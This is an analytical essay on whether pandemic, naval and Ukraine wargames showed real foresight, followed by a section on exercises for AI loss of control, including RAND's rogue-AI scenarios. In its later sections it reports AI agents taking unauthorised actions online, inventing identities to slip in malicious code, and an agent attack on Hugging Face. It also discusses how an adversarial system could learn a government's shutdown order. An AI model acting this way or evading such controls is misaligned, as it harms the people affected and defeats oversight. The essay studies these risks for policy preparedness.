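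FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). The failures, from 2024 and 2025, leave the size of the effect in doubt. But many studies with other designs have found hindsight bias, so an evaluator should assume that it exists without relying on Fischhoff's exact figures.

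Hindsight bias makes exercises look more prescient than they were, and it also leads people to blame officials unfairly. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed about 300 people. A court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, although nobody could have predicted the earthquake with any confidence. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. Someone who decides that Event 201 was obviously right can easily be just as unfair to the ministers who did nothing after it.

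### One match in forty

Suppose that organisers hold 40 exercises before the next crisis, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of resembling it. If the exercises are independent, the chance that at least one resembles the crisis is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. Even if no planner had any foresight, two would resemble it on average.

Forty is a realistic number of exercises, since Scientific American counted dozens of pandemic simulations and evaluations in the two decades before COVID-19. Assuming that they are independent is less realistic, because planners read the same reports and copy one another. If all 40 exercises used the same scenario, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of a match, but if the scenario did match, all 40 would look prescient. Several exercises that agreed before a crisis may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

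The value of a match also depends on how often planners with no special insight would have produced it. Suppose 95 per cent of insightful teams, and 90 per cent of teams that copy the usual pandemic scenario, have travellers carry the virus abroad. If travellers then spread a real virus, the match is only weak evidence of insight. Now suppose half of the insightful teams but a tenth of the copying teams pick the right family of virus. An insightful team is then five times as likely as a copying team to pick correctly. But if only one team in twenty was insightful to begin with, a correct pick raises the chance that this team was insightful from 5 to only about 21 per cent.

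### Event 201's reputation

The organisers of Event 201 did not need inside knowledge to choose a coronavirus. Coronaviruses had caused SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, and Britain had already rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (Pearce, 2019) described the invented virus as "SARS-like" in early November 2019, before anyone had reported the Wuhan outbreak.

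| Feature | Event 201 | COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of virus | Coronavirus | Coronavirus |
| International spread | Through air travellers | Through air travellers |
| Public trust | Loss of faith in government and media | Widespread misinformation and distrust |
| First known outbreak | Pig farms in Brazil | Wuhan, China |
| Deaths | 65 million in 18 months | About 15 million excess deaths in two years |
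| What slows it | Too few people left to infect | Restrictions, then vaccines and immunity from infection |

The second and third matches are nearly worthless as evidence, since other exercises had them too. The type of virus is better evidence, but two of the five British and American pandemic exercises held between 2016 and 2019 used a coronavirus, so it was not an unlikely choice. The last row is the most serious mismatch. According to RallyPoint's *The Event 201 scenario*, a repost of the organisers' text, the fictional pandemic would continue until there was a vaccine or until 80 to 90 per cent of the world's population had been exposed. Like the slow vaccine in Clade X, this made suppressing a virus look less worthwhile than it proved to be.

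At least three exercises on a respiratory outbreak took place in the last five months of 2019, so the timing of Event 201, held on 18 October, is less remarkable than it looks. Crimson Contagion had ended two months earlier, and a South Korean tabletop in December correctly placed the outbreak's origin in China, which Event 201 did not. Event 201, the one that became famous, had well-known sponsors and a shocking death toll in its scenario.

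Event 201 attracted little attention at first. The Telegraph seems to have been the only major British outlet to report on it, according to Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic*. On 17 January 2020 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners published seven recommendations from the exercise, mostly about cooperation between governments and companies. As the real outbreak grew, viral stories claimed that health experts had predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus (Snopes, *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?*). The centre replied on 24 January in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had made no prediction and that the inputs to its model were not similar to the new virus.

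Serious sources also strengthened the exercise's reputation. In August 2020 Scientific American called the timing and the choice of a coronavirus "prescient". The directors of the centre wrote in its *2019 Annual Report* (2020) that they had simulated a coronavirus pandemic, and added, "Now, we are living one". Both statements are defensible, but they make it easy to forget the scenarios that did not come true.

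The claim that the organisers knew about the pandemic in advance, or planned it, is false. People planning a secret release would be unlikely to rehearse it in front of an audience and the press. The centre's list of tabletop exercises is stronger evidence against the claim. It has five entries: smallpox attacks in 2001 and 2005, an engineered virus in 2018, a coronavirus in 2019, and another pandemic in October 2022. Only the 2019 exercise came shortly before a pandemic like the one it described. If the exercises revealed their organisers' plans, smallpox epidemics should have followed the first two, and none did.

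Between 2015 and 2017 the centre's staff also wrote a story about a pandemic called SPARS, set in 2025 to 2028, to help officials practise explaining new drugs and vaccines to the public. In December 2021 the centre had to state that this story, too, was not a prediction (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021). No SPARS pandemic began in 2025, but few of the people who shared the story in 2021 are likely to mention that.

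### Nimitz and the kamikazes

The most famous claim of foresight in wargaming comes from Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In 1960 he told officers at the Naval War College that people there had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. Hanley (2017), in *Planning for the Kamikazes*, calls this an overstatement, although he thinks repeated games did help Nimitz understand events as they unfolded.

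Norman Friedman's history of the games, quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame History* (2019), has Nimitz saying instead that "someone or other at the college" had experienced everything except the kamikazes. Playing many games makes such a claim easy to make. American officers played hundreds of games there between the wars, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*. In 300 games, an event that occurs in one game in a hundred has a 95 per cent chance of occurring at least once. But most officers would never have seen it, and nobody could have known which game to believe.

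The college's games were also sure to feature the right enemy, because the navy's main war plan was for a war with Japan. Friedman writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that each year's course ended with a month-long "Big Game", which usually simulated all or part of such a war.

There is evidence against the claim that nothing came as a surprise. Pyke (2016), a thesis on American intelligence about Japan, found that assessments of Japanese strategy and industry were accurate but those of tactics and technology were flawed, which contributed to the shock of the early defeats. The games' rules drew on the best assessments available, so they probably contained some of the same errors. According to the U.S. Navy, American carriers had successfully "attacked" Pearl Harbor in at least four major fleet exercises, yet the Japanese attack in December 1941 still caught the fleet unprepared.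 Officers had foreseen that an attack was possible but didn't expect one that morning. Nimitz was also speaking at the college 15 years after the war, and Sea History (2020) suggests that he was playing to his audience.

Stronger evidence for the games comes from 1933. Friedman reports that an evaluator's comments on that year's Big Game led the head of the navy to revise the plan for a Pacific war into the one the navy carried out from 1943 to 1945. Because the navy changed its plan ten years before carrying it out, this claim doesn't depend on anyone's memory of having been unsurprised by the war.

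### Who expected Russia to win quickly

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people expected a quick Russian victory. Only some of the sources of that expectation were games, though some people have since counted it as a failure of wargaming.

| Source | What it said | Where that came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marine Corps War College game, 2019 | Russia had already seized all of Ukraine | The opening scenario |
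| RAND games on the Baltic states, after 2014 | Russia often won, sometimes after hard fighting | Play, with strong assumptions about Russian forces |
| Commentators before the invasion | Russian armour would quickly reach the main cities | Analysis and opinion |
| Marine Corps University game, February 2022 | Russia destroyed Ukraine's air force, but Kyiv held | Play |

War on the Rocks' *How Does the Next Great Power Conflict Play Out?* (2019) describes a 2019 game about a world war. Ukraine's fall was part of the game's eight-year backstory, and no player had to fight for Ukraine, so its fall does not count as a failed forecast.

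The Baltic games were a partial failure. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) reviewed games that they had helped design or run. In Ukraine, the Russian army had supply problems almost at once, and was worse trained and equipped than they had expected. But the games simulated a different war, in which Russia greatly outnumbered the defenders. The designers also assumed that Russia would prepare more seriously for a fight with NATO. Their mistake was to assume that the Russian army was competent, and analysts who never played a game made the same mistake.

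Marine Corps University ran its four-day game in the two weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On the fifth day of the war, War on the Rocks' *The Wargame Before the War* reported that the game had matched Russian moves with "uncanny accuracy". Players had sent Russian forces towards Kyiv from both sides of the Dnieper, past Kharkiv, and out of Crimea. These matches deserve some credit, but Russia had been massing troops near those borders, so the main routes were easy to guess.

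The game's biggest miss was how Russia would win ground. In the game, Russian missiles and aircraft virtually wiped out the Ukrainian air force by the third day, and ground troops then advanced with little opposition from the air. In the real war, Ukraine was still flying more than 30 sorties a day on the fifth day. The organisers admitted this but wrote that almost everything so far had either happened in the game or come up in discussion. That standard is too loose, because players can discuss almost anything over four days. The organisers also wrote that the game would have left nobody at the Pentagon or the White House shocked. Fischhoff's third experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because people who know the outcome are poor judges of what others would have thought without knowing it.

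### A fair test

A fair test starts with a list of every exercise held in a given period, including the dull ones. The list should be made before the crisis, because exercises that did not match it are easy to lose track of afterwards. Governments could list classified exercises by date and subject alone.

Before or soon after each exercise, the organisers should write down what they expect it to show, or think it showed, as claims that somebody can later mark true or false, with a probability for each. They should leave out assumptions from the opening scenario. "Hospitals in at least three regions will run out of ventilators within 60 days of the first case" can be marked, but "A pandemic will cause disruption" is too vague.

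A Brier score then measures how accurate the probabilities were. For each claim, the scorer counts the outcome as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the probability, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The method can be applied to forecasts from the Marine Corps University team. In April 2022 it replayed the war with three-month turns and published forecasts for the coming year in Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022). The article predicted stalemate "without exception" among the teams but gave no probabilities, so the table assumes 90 per cent for each of four claims based on the article.

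| Claim for the year to April 2023 | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine's defence does not collapse | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| Russia captures neither Kyiv nor Odesa | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| Kharkiv holds out until the end of 2022 | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| Ukraine does not retake much land in the east or south | 0.9 | False | 0.81 |

The average score is 0.21. The last claim failed because Ukraine recaptured most of the occupied part of the Kharkiv region in September 2022 and the city of Kherson in November. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave all four claims 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse than the game. Giving them all 70 per cent would have scored 0.19, better than the game, because the one miss would have added less to the average.

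The game looks much better when compared with the team's own earlier view. The organisers admitted they had first expected Russia to wear Ukraine down and occupy the whole country over about four months. If they had held that view with 90 per cent confidence, they would have given the first three claims 10 per cent each and the last one 90 per cent, for a score of 0.81. They changed their minds while playing, but they had also just studied Russian losses, and that study alone might have persuaded them.

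These scores only illustrate the method. Anyone who picks four claims today already knows the outcomes, and a different four could produce much better or worse scores. A real test would need dozens of claims recorded in advance, each with a simple forecast for comparison. For an influenza pandemic, that forecast could be the historical rate of about 4 per cent a year, since four began in the century after 1918. If the organisers' probabilities are no more accurate than that over many exercises, the exercises have not helped them predict when a pandemic is likely.

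### "We were not trying to forecast"

Most organisers would say this is the wrong test, because exercises are meant to expose weaknesses and train people. Eric Toner, one of the Event 201 team, calls the centre's exercises "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. Jon Scott Logel of the Naval War College argues in a Hoover Institution essay that the college's interwar games succeeded by giving officers experience, not by predicting anything. Schneider and Ganz write that wargames "don't always get the future right" but can help highlight risks and flaws.

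An exercise shouldn't be marked down because its scenario never happened. But a claim about a weakness is a conditional forecast. The centre's January 2020 statement said that Event 201 highlighted challenges that "would likely arise in a very severe pandemic". Once a severe pandemic has happened, anyone can check whether those challenges arose.

Evaluators need a list, drawn up before the exercise, of functions that matter in a crisis, such as distributing masks or tracing contacts. Suppose the list has 50 entries, the exercise finds weaknesses in 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 (60 per cent) fail in the crisis. If 18 of the other 30 also fail, the rate is the same in both groups, and the exercise did not show which functions were more likely to fail. If only 6 of the 30 fail, the flagged functions were three times as likely to fail as the others. Evaluators should separately count functions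 that an agency repaired after the exercise, because the repairs may have prevented failures that the exercise correctly predicted.

The exercise should also reveal more weaknesses than cheaper methods, such as asking ten experienced officials to list them. COVID-19 offers a rough comparison. Scientific American reports that Clade X and Crimson Contagion brought out weaknesses in the American government that were less apparent in the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first, and in a separate evaluation overseen by the WHO. That favours exercises, although neither they nor the index revealed that the national COVID-19 test might fail.

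Claims about training need a different check, because taking part in an exercise can help people in a crisis that its scenario did not resemble. An agency could randomly choose half of its duty officers to take part in an exercise, then give all of them an unfamiliar problem a few months later. If the two halves do equally well, the exercise probably taught the participants little.

Organisers of exercises on AI loss of control can start recording forecasts before anything serious happens. As these exercises multiply, one will probably resemble the first major incident, and its organisers will be tempted to present it as proof of foresight. They would have a better case if they had recorded, for example, a 70 per cent chance that a particular cloud provider would need more than two hours to disconnect a suspect model. An unannounced test could check that forecast within three months, and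 checking a few dozen like it would show whether the exercises were finding real weaknesses.

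## Exercises on AI loss of control and what they borrow

There have already been many exercises on AI crises. RAND has run "hundreds" of simulations for officials, business leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it often means an AI system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. A public list of these simulations would make it harder to single out, after a crisis, only the ones that happened to predict it.

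### From nuclear proliferation to rogue AI

RAND developed the "Day After" method in the early 1990s, when American officials feared that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Players deal with a crisis that has already happened, then go back to the "day before" and ask what the government should have done. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) used the method in *"The Day After..." Study* to explore the future role of nuclear weapons in American strategy and long-term policy on proliferation. RAND ran its early games many times with different people from Washington's policy circles, so the games also served as a survey of which policies those people were likely to favour.

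RAND next used the Day After method again for computer networks, about two years before Eligible Receiver. In January 1995 the defence secretary set up a board on information warfare, and the Pentagon asked RAND to develop a way to identify the main issues and to test it in exercises, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

The AI games are a shorter version of the same format. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. Players did not have to prepare. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. RAND sets these games 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics and technology have otherwise hardly changed.

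In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, argue about aims and options, and recommend a course of action to the president. The second turn is set a week later, when investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide, have begun taking over factories, and do not communicate. The players decide again and look back at their first choices. Only some sessions include the "day before" discussion.

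Because the format is light, RAND can repeat a scenario with very different groups. But RAND writes both turns in advance, so nothing the players order in the first turn can stop the agents from spreading before the second, which makes the session a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame. The players also all represent the government, so nobody speaks for the company that built the agents.

### What players found missing

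Players in all four sessions wanted to know who had attacked, because the responses they preferred for each possible attacker were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

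Players doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines. Officials had no list of which systems were most at risk, and foreign companies had made many of the robots. Players fell back on the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too broad to identify which systems to unplug. In the second turn, they wanted to understand the agents' motives so they could communicate with them, much as players in the CSIS games had looked for a leader to talk to.

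Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and analysts, 15 of them junior, filled the other 33. The third session had one official among its twelve players, and the fourth had only officials. Because the mix of players varied so much, findings that came up in every session, such as doubts about shutdowns, are more reliable than those that came up in two, such as concern about the public's reaction.

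A larger synthesis by RAND covers 26 other games, held between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios. Two dealt with energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and RAND called the other three Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. The researchers collected what players thought they would need if public trust, economic stability and technical control of AI all broke down. They sorted the answers into issues to resolve, capabilities to acquire and playbooks to write.

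Two more sets of games show how widely the players and scenarios vary. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then attacks AI infrastructure. Players in these seven games included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND's own researchers. They struggled to attribute the campaign in time to respond, and saw that state officials might face it first without clear communication with federal agencies. The recommendations include giving the government a better view of advanced AI development, partnering with developers before a crisis, and naming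 who leads when a campaign crosses state lines.

These findings are all players' judgements. Nobody in the games tried to disconnect a data centre, so the belief that the government could not do it is still an opinion, although some of the people who hold it have worked in the agencies concerned. Richard Girven, who co-wrote the reports on the virus and Societal Warfare games, has described the series as a source of "structured feedback" for a field that is still largely speculative. That feedback shows what informed people worry about, but finding out whether they are right would take a test on real equipment.

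Players also don't have to pay for what they request, so each game can add capabilities to the list without removing any.

### Planning from capabilities

A participant in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 exercise doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such crisis. Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking instead which government capabilities would help in many different crises. They choose their scenarios with a grid to avoid a skew like the one towards terrorism in the National Planning Scenarios.

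The grid covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control, the concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological attacks or in cyberattacks. The researchers vary each kind along three features, each with two possible values, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves. A scenario could involve a single company's self-improving system damaging power grids, or thousands of ordinary agents in many firms gradually corrupting the information that officials rely on.

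Next, they define each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing computing power. For each scenario, a rater finds the earliest moment when the capability is needed, when a well-meaning government would know to use it, and when it could reach the target. The rater then answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario call for the capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
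- Would the response fail without it?

Finally, the rater scores its effectiveness and its harm to others, each from 1 to 3.

A government then chooses a rule for reading the ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario in which it is relevant, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. Under a worst-case rule, it earns a point only in scenarios that threaten human survival, and only if it is at least partly effective and has no substitute. Cutting off a country's electricity might score 3 for both effectiveness and harm, so it would fail the first rule but could pass the second. Ministers could choose a rule well before a crisis.

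In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in almost all scenarios and ranked near the top under most rules. They ranked much lower under a rule that counted only capabilities that could decisively change the crisis without severe harm. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing an AI system where it was deployed met it in 32 per cent, the highest share.

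Some loss-of-control scenarios would require up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, and a government would struggle to have them all ready. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, all of them would be ready only 28 per cent of the time. The team also compared what each kind of crisis would demand with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more.

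These numbers are weak evidence. The 13 capabilities were only a fifth of the 65 on the team's list, and each was rated at most twice. The team's definition of necessity also raises the count, because a capability qualifies if other necessary measures depend on it. Detection, for example, becomes necessary whenever containment does. And since the team gave every scenario equal weight, the design of the grid still influences which capabilities rank highest. The researchers acknowledge that another team would have drawn a different grid.

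The method could still help a control team choose scenarios. Two small tabletop exercises a year could cover all eight loss-of-control combinations in four years, instead of always using the scenario of a rogue system that copies itself.

### What companies and governments rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were also privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The headline resembles the name of RAND's method, but the article doesn't suggest that the companies use it.

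Much of this planning is about politics. According to Curi, the companies see no chance of new regulation passing now but want to shape the laws Congress would consider after a disaster, so they mainly try to educate its members. OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and do not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies were considering both a rogue AI and people who misuse available models, but Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* described the planning as preparation for a rogue AI.

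Preparing for a hearing in Congress is different from practising how to stop one's own agents. The companies may well do both, but security staff are less likely than policy staff to discuss their drills with reporters. Members of Congress need to learn about AI before a crisis, but if developers are their main teachers, Congress could write the developers' assumptions about what can be shut down into law without questioning them, just as Dark Winter's assumptions about smallpox spread with its scenario.

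Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. No one defined "major", so the forecast will be hard to check in October 2027.

Company exercises also need someone responsible for the follow-up. CTech reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which anticipated extreme risks, days after the company disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Preparedness work continued elsewhere in the company, so the change may not have weakened it. But after any reorganisation, someone should check that each unfinished corrective action is still assigned to someone.

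Serving officials from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies took part in RAND's rogue-AI sessions. RAND initiated the work and funded it from its own income and donations, so no department had to respond to the findings. A government might keep its own exercise secret, as the Pentagon did with SIGMA, so the public record may understate how much officials have practised.

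Britain's AI Security Institute has had some practice with a real case. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a cyber test in which AI agents took unauthorised actions online in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source software project, but a human maintainer refused it. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This was an easy case because the institute was running the test and had deliberately allowed internet access. A government facing somebody else's system would probably take longer, and an exercise could measure how much longer.

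### The old and new exercises compared

| Exercise | Opponent | Pace | Players | Findings published? | Owner of follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIGMA, 1962–67 | Red team of officials and officers | Usually two to four simulated months | Up to the heads of the CIA and the Air Force | Secret at the time | Left to the officials who heard the results |
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Government hackers | Real time, over five days | Several agencies | Declassified later | Joint Staff |
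| Dark Winter, 2001 | Scripted epidemic | Three meetings covering two simulated weeks | Mostly former senior officials | Yes | None; the designers briefed officials |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Scripted epidemic | Real time, over three days | Ministers and local responders | In 2020, after legal action | A board that stopped meeting for a year |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | Suspected AI incident, with some players as China | One workshop | Symposium participants | Short summary | None |
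| RAND's rogue-AI sessions, 2025 | Scripted AI agents | Two turns, a simulated week apart | Officials, former officials and analysts | Yes, that October | None |
| OpenAI's preparedness exercises | Not public | Not public | Company teams | No | The company |

RAND's rogue-AI sessions have more in common with Dark Winter than with SIGMA or Eligible Receiver. They put influential people in a room with a script, which makes them easy to run and good at drawing attention. But the scripted opponent can't react, and the ability to react is what would make a real rogue system hardest to stop. RAND could keep the two-hour format and add a small red team that chooses the agents' next move between turns. This would make the groups harder to compare, so RAND might do it in only half the sessions.

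The AI exercises compare well on publication. RAND released its findings within about half a year of the first session, while English councils waited more than three years for the conclusions of Cygnus. The AI exercises are weak on follow-up. RAND can recommend that the government learn to shut down compromised robots, but it can't assign the job to anyone.

### Whether AI is too different

One objection is that AI is too unlike earlier hazards for this comparison to help. Gruetzemacher regards loss of control as a separate field of policy that needs its own plans, because an adversarial system would adapt and work against the response. The influenza virus in Cygnus could not react to the government's announcements. Officials who have practised only on such threats may have learned to gather evidence, announce a plan and tighten it gradually, which could give an adaptive system time to prepare.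 Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues also offer the objection some support, since they suggest that existing agencies could improvise much less in a loss of control than in a cyberattack.

The argument for borrowing from other crisis exercises is that exercises mainly test institutions, and the same institutions would respond to an AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. The three hazards had little in common, but in each case officials built the networks they needed during the crisis instead of before it. RAND's players complained about slow attribution, unclear federal and state roles and weak links with companies, problems also familiar from cyber and pandemic exercises.

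The similar complaints are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who have spent their careers in meetings between agencies may find a coordination problem in any scenario. Better evidence comes from July 2026, when Hugging Face and OpenAI did not speak about the attack until about four days after Hugging Face announced it. A rehearsed list of contacts could have shortened that delay, and writing one would not have required special knowledge of AI.

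The circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidental loss of control are also borrowed ideas, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. He expects such an incident to stop once people break the links between the systems involved. The two sides disagree mainly about adversarial systems, against which a well-rehearsed routine could become a weakness. A system that had read the plan would know which data centres the government meant to disconnect first. Mengesha and colleagues answer a similar worry about their own work by saying that an adversary could infer the gaps anyway. That is plausible for a list of government functions but much less so for the order of a shutdown.

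A control team could test this by running the same scenario with two red teams, only one of which has read the government's plan. If the informed team does much better across several pairs of runs, officials should keep the sequence of disconnections secret or vary it.
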